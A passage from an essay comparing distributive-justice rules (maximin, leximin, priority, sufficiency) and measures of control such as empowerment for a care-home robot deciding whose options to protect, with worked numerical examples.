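where *u(c)* is the utility of having *c* bits of control. Ruth has 5 bits either way, so policy 2 is better exactly when *u(2) − u(1)* is greater than *u(4) − u(2)*. If every bit is worth the same, policy 3 wins. But if going from 2 outcomes to 4 matters more to people than going from 4 to 16, then policy 2 wins. Harsanyi's method therefore doesn't automatically sacrifice Ines. It requires someone to find out how much each change matters, which leximin does not.

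Harsanyi's best-known case against the difference principle involves a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, Patient A, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while Patient B, who has terminal cancer, would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the drug to B, who is less fortunate, though it would do far more good for A.

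The case is less decisive than it looks, because maximin compares people's levels under each option, not the levels they start from. Whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia. If we measure levels by remaining life, the lowest level is zero either way, so maximin is indifferent and leximin gives the drug to A. Harsanyi's result follows only if B's cancer makes B's life worse overall than A's would be even if A died now.

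Another of his examples avoids this problem. A society has spare resources that it cannot divide. It can teach advanced mathematics to a person with an exceptional gift and passion for it, or train a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so under maximin he gets the training.

Rawls answered in 1974, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and that he had never meant it for small decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thought this a very poor defense. He replied that the examples have nothing to do with scale, since a country also has to decide whether its medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He added that if different principles apply to large and small groups,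 someone should be able to say at what number of people the principle changes, and why.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake about decision theory. Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi included them to model an impersonal concern for everyone. Lara Buchak takes an intermediate view, assuming an equal chance of being anyone but giving more weight to the worse positions. Under such a rule, policy 2 beats policy 3 if the lowest position gets more than twice the weight of the second lowest. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the equal-chance assumption that Buchak shares with Harsanyi.

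### From a society to an afternoon

If we take Rawls's answer at face value, his argument doesn't apply to the care home, because a robot deciding whom to take into the garden is much more like a doctor with patients than like a constitution. His argument also leaves out people like Ines and Omar, who can't get about without help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls came to define the least advantaged as people who take a full part in economic cooperation and whose needs fall within the normal range. He left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles, which he did not work out.

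Control may also be the wrong kind of good for maximin. Being able to leave a room seems closer to freedom of movement than to income, and Rawls's theory requires basic liberties to be equal and does not allow a society to trade them for economic gains. He would probably have objected to locking the ward under policy 4 whatever the lowest level of control turned out to be.

If we apply his conditions for maximin anyway, the one about intolerable alternatives may hold, since having only 1 bit might be intolerable for Ines. But maximin is supposed to guarantee a minimum that people have little reason to improve on, and here it guarantees 2 bits when the home has decided that everyone needs 4. Omar has good reason to care about rising from 2 bits to 4. Fallback rules will often have this problem, because the robot needs one only when it cannot give everyone the minimum that the home considered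 satisfactory.

The veil does carry over as a way of testing a rule. A manufacturer that installs the same fallback rule in ten thousand care homes is creating something like an institution. Future residents can't know whether they will be in Ines's position or Omar's, so it is reasonable to ask which rule they would accept. The veil doesn't settle the answer, because Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned from behind it and reached different rules. Researchers have tried versions of it on volunteers, but those experiments test what people choose, whereas Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what it would be rational to choose.

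The argument from reciprocity carries over less well. Ines could complain that policy 3 improves Omar's afternoon at her expense, and Rawls thought that sacrificing one person's interests for another's greater gain treats the first person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that we use people as means when we use their bodies or abilities, not when we deny them resources to which they had no prior right. He added that if denying resources did count, it would be worse to refuse one person a large benefit for the sake of a small one to another. The floors complicate his reply because the home has made Ines a promise, although it has made Omar the same one.

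### Levelling down

Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) describes a different objection, the levelling down objection, which applies to people who value equality for its own sake. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, then anything that removes the inequality must be good in one way. A natural disaster that reduced the better off to the level of everyone else would be an improvement in one way, and so would blinding everyone who can see.

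He asks us to compare an outcome in which everyone is at the same level with one in which some people are at that level and the others are better off. Policies 1 and 2 have this structure. A rule that minimized the gap between the highest and lowest levels would require keeping the garden door shut. Maximin permits this without requiring it, and leximin forbids it.

Leximin never levels down, though it comes close when the rug in the hallway slows the robot. Shutting the door then isn't levelling down, because Ines gains a thousandth of a bit, even though Ruth is worse off.

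Most egalitarians care about other things besides equality, so they can agree that the robot should open the door. In a passage that Parfit quotes, the philosopher Larry Temkin says that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but that this is no reason to blind anybody. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderates" if they think that a gain for some that harms nobody always makes things better overall, despite the added inequality. Their concern for equality can still matter when a change harms some people. If everyone started at 100, moderates would welcome a change that raised half the people to 200 and left the rest at 100, but they might oppose one that raised half to 200 and lowered the rest to 70, although the total would rise.

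"Strong" egalitarians think the added inequality can make things worse overall even when nobody loses, so they might keep the door shut. Others believe in equality only as a matter of fair treatment. They don't think inequality is bad in itself, so they can say there is no reason to reduce it unless someone benefits. Parfit finds the levelling down objection powerful but not decisive.

Another, more practical reply is that inequality can damage self-respect, cause conflict and put some people in the power of others. Parfit leaves these effects aside because he wants to know whether inequality is bad in itself, but the designer of a robot has to consider them. Suppose that when the garden door is open, Ruth can also lock the ward from outside. If the robot predicts that she won't, its estimate of Ines's control may stay at 2 bits, even though Ines now depends on Ruth's goodwill. Keeping the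 door shut would look like levelling down, but it would protect Ines from a power over her that the robot had failed to measure.

Levelling down already happens in machine learning. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods reduce the gap between groups by making the model work worse for the better-served group, or even for every group. For example, a screening program that finds 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another could achieve equality by missing more cancers in the first group. They propose setting minimum acceptable rates of performance for every group instead, which is similar to a floor.

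### Small gains and large losses

Leximin avoids the levelling down objection because it lets people rise when nobody below them loses. The more serious worry arises when somebody below them loses, even slightly.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), pointed out that under maximin any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the better off, as long as the loss doesn't take them below that person's level. Maximin would therefore seem to require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if the cost reduced the rest of the population to poverty. Harsanyi describes a similar case, in which an expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many others of higher education. Harsanyi quotes Arrow as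 saying that maximin and utilitarianism would mostly agree in practice, and that maximin would be unacceptable in a world where they did not. Harsanyi thought that we live in such a world, at least in some important cases.

Rawls knew about this problem. He admitted that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain to turn on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He even gave a mathematical version, with two options and two possible circumstances:

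| | First circumstance | Second circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | *n* |
| Option B | 1/*n* | 1 |

Maximin always selects option B, because 1/*n* is more than 0. When *n* is 2, option B gives 0.5 or 1 and the alternative gives 0 or 2, so caution seems reasonable. When *n* is a million, choosing option B means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls accepted that following maximin becomes irrational at some point as *n* increases.

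He answered that real societies do not face such choices. He argued that in a competitive economy with equal liberties and fair opportunities, large gains for the better off generally pay for training or for organizing work in ways that also help the worst off, and extreme gaps tend to shrink. Whether or not he was right about economies, a robot could face such choices, because its options depend on corridors, doors and batteries. A building could easily be laid out so that giving Ines a trivial benefit makes everybody else lose the afternoon.

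### The person who absorbs everything

Arrow's medical procedures also raise a problem about time. If help barely improves someone's position, that person is still the worst off afterwards, so they also have first claim on the next hour of help.

Suppose Ines's condition has worsened. Without help, she has 1 bit of control and the other two have 2 bits each. The robot has six hours to divide among them. Each hour of help adds 1 bit for Omar or Ruth, but only a tenth of a bit for Ines. Maximin and leximin both assign all six hours to Ines, because she would need ten to catch up with the others. This produces (1.6, 2, 2). If the robot instead spent two hours with each resident, the result would be (1.2, 4, 4), and Omar and Ruth would reach their floors.

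A designer could limit this by changing both the floor and the rule. Suppose the home lowers Ines's floor to 1.6 bits, the most the robot could give her, and uses leximin on shortfalls. If the robot visits in whole hours, it will spend two hours with each resident, which leaves Ines 0.4 bits short and the others at their floors. The drawback is that the home promises Ines less because she is harder to help.

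### The person who cannot be helped

Now suppose that spending time with Ines makes no difference to her control. As with the unconscious resident, maximin then ranks spending the six hours helping Omar and Ruth no higher than doing nothing. If someone is stuck at 0 bits, maximin would even allow the robot to lock everyone else in their rooms.

Leximin fixes this by giving Omar and Ruth three hours each, for a result of (1, 5, 5). But the fix works only if the robot cannot help Ines at all. If an hour with her produced even a millionth of a bit, leximin would again assign her all six hours, leaving Omar and Ruth at 2 bits each. A rounding error in the robot's model of Ines could therefore deprive them of all their time with the robot.

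Even when the repair works, leximin only shifts absolute priority to the next-worst-off person. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* gives an example in which leximin selects (6, 6, 2) over (55, 5, 2), although the second-worst-off person gains 1 unit and the best-off person loses 49.

### Priority that other people can outweigh

Many people who share the concern behind maximin would rather give the worst off extra weight than always put them first. Parfit calls this the priority view. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still matter more. Parfit compares being badly off to being at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, badly off people have priority because of their own level, not because of the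 gap between them and others, so on this view levelling down is in no way good.

Parfit begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city with special treatment for the second child, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the children's levels at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb, though he warns that such figures are rough. Leximin selects the city. A priority view might select either, depending on how much extra weight it gives to the worse-off child. If we add the square roots or logarithms of the two levels, the suburb scores higher. If we add −1/*c* for each child's level *c*, the city scores slightly higher.

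The −1/*c* formula protects Ines by favoring policy 2 over policy 3, but it doesn't let her take up all of the robot's time. In the example with six hours, it assigns two to each resident. If an hour with Ines gave her only a hundredth of a bit, the formula would assign her none and the others three each. The robot would still help Ines first if an hour did more for her. Its decision depends on how much it can achieve, which seems more reasonable than depending on whether it can achieve anything at all.

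The usual complaint against the priority view is that enough small benefits can outweigh any loss. Under the −1/*c* formula, taking Ines from 2 bits to 1 would be justified if it gave 1,253 people at 5 bits another hundredth of a bit each. This can't happen among three residents, but it could in an AI system with a million users. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, describes how the philosopher Campbell Brown tried to prevent such results by giving absolute priority to everyone below a threshold. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, who defend the ordinary priority view, find it counterintuitive that morality should contain such a boundary. A control floor at least gives the boundary a practical meaning. With a floor of 4 bits, the 1,253 people already have what the home considers enough, so under Brown's view their gains could not outweigh Ines's loss.

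Parfit's argument is also hard to apply to control, because it assumes that each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it, and nobody has shown that this is true of bits. If the first few bits are worth more to people than later ones, a formula that favors low levels might only be correcting for that difference, without giving the worst off any extra priority.

### Ten people and forty units

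Sometimes a small amount of help is useless. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need 5 units of some resource, such as food or medicine, to survive. Only 40 units exist, so if they are shared equally, everyone gets 4 and dies. Frankfurt used the case to attack equality, but it is just as awkward for maximin applied to units, because the lowest share is as high as possible when everyone has 4.

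The result changes if we apply the rules to survival, counting 1 for a person who lives and 0 for a person who dies.

| Rule | What it selects | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin or leximin on units | 4 units for everyone | 0 |
| Maximin on survival | Any distribution | 0 to 8 |
| Leximin on survival | 5 units for each of eight people | 8 |
| Headcount, with the threshold at 5 units | 5 units for each of eight people | 8 |

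At least two of the ten people die whatever anyone does, so the lowest level of survival is always 0 and maximin ranks every distribution equally, including the one that kills all ten. Leximin saves eight, as headcount does, because with only two levels, raising the sorted list means moving as many people as possible to the higher one.

Someone would still have to decide which eight people live. Drawing lots would give each person an 80% chance of survival, and no procedure could give everybody more than that. Applying maximin to people's chances therefore means holding a fair lottery for eight places. Eight people would survive under this version, whereas applying maximin to units would lead to everyone's death, and applying it to survival would permit anything.

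Help from a robot can come in indivisible amounts too. If a robot needs five minutes to get each of ten residents out of bed and into a wheelchair, and it has forty minutes, maximin on minutes would be a silly rule. It would give each resident four minutes and leave all ten sitting on the edge of their beds. Maximin on control would not favor this split, since nobody gains any control from it. But two residents must stay in bed whatever the robot does, so maximin on control would not require it to help the other eight, whereas leximin on control would.

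Whether policy 3 is like this depends on how much a resident gains between 2 and 4 bits. If a resident needs 4 bits to get through an afternoon and anything less is almost useless, then Ines loses little when she drops from 2 bits to 1, while Omar gains nearly everything. If 4 bits is just a convenient target and smaller amounts still have some value, then Ines's loss is real and Frankfurt's case doesn't support favoring Omar.

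### Whether the numbers should count

Saving eight people instead of none is an easy choice because nobody does worse, but the choice is harder when saving more people means letting somebody else die. John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, describes a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that five deaths are not a greater loss than one from anyone's point of view, because each person can lose only their own life.

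Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that we save the five because we give equal weight to saving each person, so more people count for more. Another reply, associated with the philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, avoids adding up lives. If one person's life were at stake on each side, the two claims would balance. Adding a second person to one side should make some difference, and it can do so only by breaking the tie.

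Leximin follows the tie-breaking pattern. If the one person lives, the sorted list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and if the five live, it is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The lists match in the first position, but the value in the second position is higher if the five live, so leximin favors saving them. Maximin compares only the first position, so it is indifferent. It would allow Taurek's coin flip, but it would also allow someone to choose the one person on a whim.

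However, leximin considers the number of people only when their losses are equally bad. Suppose the one person would die with a headache and the five would die without one. The one person's death is now the worst outcome, so leximin gives that person the whole drug and lets the five die. A headache seems a poor reason to change the decision. Someone who accepts the tie-breaking argument could say that losses of nearly the same size should also balance, but this, like any tolerance in leximin, risks producing cycles.

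### The people whom headcount leaves behind

Headcount handles the drug and the forty units well, but helping people who will remain below the threshold counts for nothing under it, and the people furthest below are the least likely to reach it. Paula Casal raised this concern in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007). Timmer discusses an example from Liam Shields in which having enough means having 100 units, which is a very good life, and we can raise either one person from 99 to 100 or another from 1 to 99. Under headcount, we should help the first, because the second would still not have enough.

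Policy 3 leaves Ines in a similar position. Once headcount has selected it, the rule treats leaving her with 1 bit the same as leaving her with none. Even if the robot could give her half a bit more on its way past, headcount would provide no reason to do so.

Timmer defends headcount by arguing that both critics and supporters have misunderstood its role, and that it can be one reason among several. If having enough matters in itself, then an outcome in which more people have enough must be better in one way, even if it isn't always better overall. In his example, there are two people and the threshold is 10 units. Someone who gives headcount some weight might prefer (10, 7) to (9, 8), because one person reaches the threshold and the other loses only 1 unit, but could still prefer (9, 8) to (10, 1), because the second person's loss is too large.

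We can put Timmer's idea into numbers with the squared rule from the axioms for thresholds, which adds up squared shortfalls and charges a fixed penalty *p* for each person below the threshold:

| Distribution | Squared shortfalls | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 1 + 4 | 2*p* | 5 + 2*p* |
| (10, 7) | 0 + 9 | *p* | 9 + *p* |
| (10, 1) | 0 + 81 | *p* | 81 + *p* |

A lower total is better, so any penalty between 4 and 76 produces the ranking that Timmer describes. Most people could probably agree on a penalty within such a wide range. The care home case leaves less room for disagreement, because the choice between policies 2 and 3 depends on whether the penalty is above 1. A designer who accepts Timmer's defense still has to decide how much it is worth, in itself, for Omar to reach 4 bits.

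## Calculations: how the measure of control decides who is worst off

The arguments about Ines and Omar relied on the numbers given in the care home's table. A real robot has to calculate those numbers, and several reasonable methods give different results for who has the least control. Leximin gives that person absolute priority, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of rule.

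### What leximin needs from a measure

To apply leximin, the robot has to know who has less control than whom, but not by how much. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's level *c* therefore doesn't change the ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers used this property to derive leximin.

The number of outcomes a person can reliably choose among, 2 to the power of *c*, is such a function. Policy 2 becomes (4, 4, 32) and policy 3 becomes (2, 16, 32). Ines still has the lowest level under policy 3, and leximin still selects policy 2.

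Under some rival rules, the choice of policy depends on the units. With floors of 4 bits, the squared shortfalls add up to 8 for policy 2 and 9 for policy 3, so a rule that minimizes this total narrowly favors policy 2. If we count outcomes instead, the floors are 16 and the totals are 288 for policy 2 and 196 for policy 3, so the same rule selects policy 3. A designer who uses that rule has to decide whether people care about bits or outcomes, but leximin on levels doesn't require that decision.

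If control changes during the afternoon and the robot takes an average, the choice of unit can change who is worse off. Suppose one resident has no control (1 outcome) for the first half and 4 bits (16 outcomes) for the second. The average is 2 bits if the robot averages bits, or 8.5 outcomes if it averages outcomes. Another resident has a steady 2.5 bits, or about 5.7 outcomes. The first resident is worse off in bits, but the second is worse off in outcomes. The robot can switch units without changing who is worse off only after it has settled on one level per person.

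### Rescaling one person at a time

Leximin's ranking can change when the rescaling differs from person to person. Suppose that before the robot arrived, Ines had 1 bit of control, Omar had 8 and Ruth had 5, and the home wants to compare the share of that control each person keeps. Or suppose the home compares shortfalls, but has set Ines's floor at 2 bits and the others' floors at 4. The table lists Ines, Omar and Ruth in that order.

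| What leximin compares | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 4, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Outcomes | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 32 | 2, 16, 32 | 16, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Share of earlier control | 200%, 25%, 40% | 200%, 25%, 100% | 100%, 50%, 100% | 400%, 12.5%, 20% | 3 |
| Shortfalls (floors 2, 4, 4) | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 3 |

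If we measure control as a share of what each person had before, Omar is the worst off under policy 2 because he keeps only a quarter of his. Policy 3 raises his share to half, and Ines keeps all of her single bit. I doubt this measure should decide who gets priority, because it gives the weakest claims to people who never had much control. The shortfall version is easier to defend, but only if the home had a good reason to promise Ines less.

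When floors differ, the unit of control can also change who has the largest shortfall. A resident with 0 bits and a floor of 2 is 2 bits short, while one with 5 bits and a floor of 6 is 1 bit short. Counted in outcomes, the first has 1 against a floor of 4 and is 3 short, while the second has 32 against a floor of 64 and is 32 short. Switching from bits to outcomes can therefore change the result of leximin on shortfalls, though not of leximin on levels.

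This can happen even if nobody rescales a person deliberately. The robot's map of Ines's part of the building might record which half of a room she is in, while its map of Omar's part records only the room. If she can choose the half as well as the room, she has twice as many outcomes under every policy, which adds 1 bit to her level. Policy 2 becomes (3, 2, 5) and policy 3 becomes (2, 4, 5). Their lowest levels now tie at 2, and policy 3 wins on the second-lowest level, 4 against 3. Ines would then have half the options she has under policy 2, because the map of her rooms is more detailed.

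### Nora and Victor

Researchers have used several quantities to measure control, or as substitutes that are easier to compute. These quantities agree in a simple world where only the person's own actions change anything, but they can disagree badly in other worlds.

Imagine two more residents on a corridor of eight rooms. Nora's wheelchair takes her to one of the eight at random, whichever button she presses. Victor's reliably takes him to whichever of the first four rooms he chooses. Victor has far more control than Nora in the ordinary sense.

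The simplest measure counts the states a person can reach. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) calls this "discrete choice" and notes that it ignores the probabilities of reaching those states. A second measure, "entropic choice" or state entropy, uses these probabilities to calculate how uncertain the person's later state is. Neither measure shows whether the person's actions caused the variety. The variance of end states, which measures how widely the final positions spread, has the same flaw and also depends on the distances between those positions.

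Empowerment does measure the link between action and result. The maximum mutual information between the two, over all ways of acting, is sometimes called potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under one particular way of acting. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that potential empowerment rates a state, whereas effective empowerment rates a set of policies from that state.

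Finally, Heitzig and Potham measure power by the goals a person could attain. For each possible goal *g*, they take the probability *C* that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for any delay, and compute

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

A larger ζ puts more weight on goals that the person can attain reliably. The paper derives this form from axioms and suggests ζ = 2. For Nora and Victor, we can let the goals be the eight rooms, ignore delay, and assume that Victor chooses each option with equal probability when a measure depends on his behavior.

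| Measure | Nora | Victor | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 8 | 4 | Victor |
| State entropy | 3 bits | 2 bits | Victor |
| Variance of end states | 5.25 | 1.25 | Victor |
| Potential empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits | Nora |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits | Nora |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) | −3 bits | 2 bits | Nora |

Nora's power is negative because the squares of her eight one-in-eight chances add up to 8/64, and log₂(8/64) is −3. Heitzig and Potham also count goals that a person has already attained, which keeps the figure from going below zero. If each resident starts with one such goal, Nora has 0.17 bits and Victor has 2.32.

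A robot that applied leximin to any of the first three measures would help Victor first and might not detect any problem with Nora's wheelchair. The variance result also depends on which four rooms Victor can choose from. If they were the two at each end of the corridor, his variance would be 9.25 and Nora would be worse off by that measure, although he would still have a choice among four rooms.

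I think this is enough to rule out the first three as measures for a control floor, at least where the robot or other people also move things around. Yang and colleagues make a similar point in favor of empowerment. A state can remain accessible only because someone else brings it about, so an assistant can remove a bystander's influence without changing any measure based on access.

### Influence that nobody wants

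Empowerment and goal-attainment power lead to the same conclusion about Nora, but they can lead to different conclusions about other people. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has three steps and a board of seven switches. At each step they can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which gives 8 options per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. None of their four possible goals involves the switches, so they can attain nothing they might want. Under a different interface, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any of the four goals with certainty, but empowerment falls to about 3.7 bits.

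If one resident had the switches and another had the useful interface, leximin would give priority to the second resident when applied to empowerment, but to the first when applied to goal-attainment power. Measuring goal-attainment power depends on someone having listed the right goals. If the first resident loves flipping switches and the list omits this, the robot will treat that resident as helpless even though they are content.

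Such cases may be rare, but the two measures also disagree in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was also a goal, which removes the problem with the switches. They compared empowerment with a score that always rises with goal-attainment power (calculated with ζ = 1), and the average rank correlation within an environment was 0.58. This means that if we placed two people in two random states of one of these environments, the measures would disagree about who was worse off about 21% of the time.

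### What the robot assumes about the person

Potential empowerment assumes that a person uses the available actions ideally. Calculating effective empowerment requires a description of how the person will actually behave, and the choice of description can change who is ranked worst off.

Suppose the robot uses Victor's real habits, which are to go to the first room 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. His effective empowerment drops from 2 bits to about 0.24, although nothing stops him from going elsewhere. Anyone who knows what they want and always does it would have 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe pursuing a goal and maximizing this kind of information as opposites, since maximizing it requires randomness.

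Assuming that people act at random avoids penalizing them for their habits but distorts the measure in other ways. In the algorithm that Yang and colleagues use, a simulated person takes one known action, and then everyone, including that person, moves at random for the remaining steps. A woman who faces two forks in succession, leading to four different rooms, has 2 bits of potential empowerment, but the algorithm gives her only 1 because it randomizes her second turn. A man with a single three-way choice and nothing after it has 1.58 bits under either method. He is therefore worse off by potential empowerment, but she is worse off by the algorithm.

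The problem is harder outside grid worlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses effective empowerment to train writing and coding assistants. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how the human would actually behave, which nobody knows, so the method substitutes a language model's estimate of what the person would write next. It treats text the model can predict as text the human gains little by writing, so the assistant learns to complete it. This is sensible for one user, but in a comparison between users, people whose style the model predicts well would appear to have less influence.

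Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for mistakes. Suppose a resident is nine times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other option. With *k* options, she gets what she wants with probability 9/(8 + *k*). When ζ = 2, her power is

$$\log_2\!\left[k\left(\frac{9}{8+k}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Four options give her 1.17 bits of goal-attainment power, eight give her 1.34 and 64 give her 0. Eight is the best size for her menu. A resident with 64 options therefore has more empowerment than one with four (6 bits compared with 2) but less goal-attainment power.

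This seems useful, since a menu of 64 dishes may well leave a confused person worse off than a menu of four, but it also lets the robot raise someone's measured power by taking options away. If the robot believes that a resident is only three times as likely to choose what he wants as any other option, a menu of two items maximizes his measured power. Reducing his choice from eight items to two would raise it from −0.47 bits to 0.17. If the robot has underestimated his ability to choose, leximin will count this loss of freedom as help for the worst off.

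### How far ahead the robot looks

One resident can reach four places within a minute, but a locked door stops him from going any further. Another moves slowly and can reach only two places within a minute, but 32 within half an hour. The second resident has less control if the robot looks one minute ahead (1 bit against 2), but the first has less if it looks half an hour ahead (2 bits against 5).

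Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences in an exact calculation of empowerment by the number of actions. With five actions, three steps produce 125 sequences and ten steps produce nearly ten million. Yang and colleagues used three steps throughout.

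A very long horizon has another drawback. People can eventually get almost anywhere from anywhere, so, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out, empowerment becomes nearly the same in every state. Under leximin, tiny differences between nearly equal levels would then decide who comes first. The paper proposes adding up empowerment over several horizons, with less weight on the longer ones, and argues that this removes the need to pick a horizon, but somebody still has to pick the weights. If the one-minute figure has a weight of 1 and the half-hour figure a weight of λ, the man behind the locked door scores 2 + 2λ and the slow resident scores 1 + 5λ. The slow resident is worse off when λ is below 1/3, and the man behind the locked door is worse off when it is above 1/3.

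Goal-attainment power has the same issue because of its discount for delay. With ζ = 2 and a discount of 1% per minute, 32 goals half an hour away give 4.13 bits, more than the 1.97 bits from four goals a minute away. With a discount of 10% per minute, the distant goals give −4.12 bits and the near ones 1.70. For a control floor, I would base the horizon on residents' ordinary plans, because a measure that covers only the next minute is of little use to someone who wants to spend the afternoon in the garden.

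### Noisy estimates

Even with an agreed measure, the robot has only estimates of each person's control, and leximin starts from the lowest one. Suppose everyone has the same control and the robot's errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for each person. The lowest estimate is then on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value among 10 people, and 2.51 below among 100. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a bit, these gaps are about 0.39 and 0.63 bits.

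The robot would then give absolute priority to whoever happened to get the lowest estimate. It might also wrongly conclude that it needs a fallback rule. Suppose everyone has 4.5 bits of control and a floor of 4, with the same quarter-bit error. The chance that someone appears to be below their floor is about 2% with one person, 21% with 10 and 90% with 100.

Noise also biases the robot's choice of policy against equality. Suppose one policy gives 100 people 3 bits each, while another gives one person 2.6 bits and the other 99 people 5 bits each. The first has the higher minimum, so maximin and leximin should both select it. But the lowest estimate under the first policy averages about 2.37 bits, because any of the 100 estimates could be the lowest. Under the second, it averages 2.6 bits, because the other 99 estimates are too high to be the lowest. The robot would therefore choose the wrong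 policy about 80% of the time.

Unequal errors make things worse. If nine residents have a standard error of 0.1 bits and the tenth has 0.5, perhaps because she arrived last week, the newcomer will look worst off about 38% of the time instead of 10%. The robot would often wrongly give priority to people it understands poorly, and they would also often appear better off than they are.

A simple estimate of mutual information from a small sample is too high on average, because chance makes actions and results look related. With four buttons and 20 simulated runs per button, Nora's estimated empowerment would average about 0.2 bits, although her true level is 0.

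Running 16 times as many simulations cuts random error to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce errors in the robot's map or in its model of what people do. Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average would help with the newcomer and with false alarms about floors. If all the errors are the same size, though, every estimate moves towards the average by the same fraction, so the order stays the same and leximin still chooses the same person to help first.

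### Van Parijs and real freedom

One response to the comparison problem is to stop measuring the size of people's freedom. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs holds that a just society gives those with the least "real freedom" as much of it as possible. Real freedom is having the means, and not merely the right, to do whatever one might want. *Resource Egalitarianism and the Limits to Basic Income* (Williams 1999) quotes a full leximin version of this principle from Van Parijs's *Real Freedom for All* (1995). In that version, if two arrangements are equally good for the person with the least opportunity, the choice between them depends on how they treat "the next person up the scale".

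This sounds like leximin on control, but Williams also quotes Van Parijs's denial that institutions must maximize the size of the worst off's freedom. Van Parijs instead compares the resources that people receive, so nobody has to count the lives that those resources make possible. Birnbaum (2004) explains in *Real-Libertarianism, Structural Injustice and the Democratic Ideal* that the value of a resource is what others lose by going without it. In *Unjust inequalities. Is maximin the answer?*, Van Parijs argues that this favors the highest unconditional income that a society can sustain, partly in cash and partly in services such as healthcare.

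Equal resources are not enough for people who can do less with them. Van Parijs addresses this with a condition called undominated diversity, set out in *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity* (1990). One person's endowment, including abilities and disabilities, dominates another's if everybody would prefer it, whatever their idea of a good life. The dominated person is owed compensation until at least one person would no longer prefer the dominating endowment.

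In the care home, we might give each resident an equal claim on the robot's time, and give Ines extra time if all the residents would rather be in Omar's position than in hers. This method doesn't measure control in bits, so it doesn't matter whose rooms have the better map.

The first problem is that a single unusual preference can cancel someone's claim. Gough (1996), in *Justifying Basic Income?*, notes that if just one person preferred blindness to sight, blind people would get no extra help. Van Parijs recognizes this and relies on a large, open and diverse society to limit strange results. But although diversity makes it less likely that everyone shares an odd preference, it makes it more likely that somebody has one. If one person in ten thousand would rather be in Ines's position, a home with three residents will probably never include such a person, while an AI system with a million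 users will have about a hundred.

Gough also reports an objection from the philosopher Brian Barry, who thinks we can't identify special needs without some shared idea of a normal level of activity. A control floor supplies such an idea, but someone has to set the floor. *Real Freedom for All Revisited*, a 2017 article in *Basic Income Studies*, keeps the goal of real freedom but disputes undominated diversity.

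Gough argues that compensation could also reduce the basic income to zero in poorer countries, because it has first claim on public money. Van Parijs expected a substantial basic income to remain in rich countries, where only a small minority would need extra transfers. He gives the condition requiring compensation only a "soft" priority, so he accepts a small violation if it allows a large improvement elsewhere.

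To apply the condition, a robot would also have to know what people prefer, which measures of control were supposed to make unnecessary. The condition is also pass-or-fail, so it doesn't rank the arrangements that fail. Everyone would probably prefer Ruth's 32 outcomes to Ines's options under both policy 2 and policy 3, so both fail. Policy 1 might well pass, because it keeps Ruth indoors with the others. Undominated diversity could therefore favor levelling down if it were the only fallback rule.

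### Comparing shares of what was attainable

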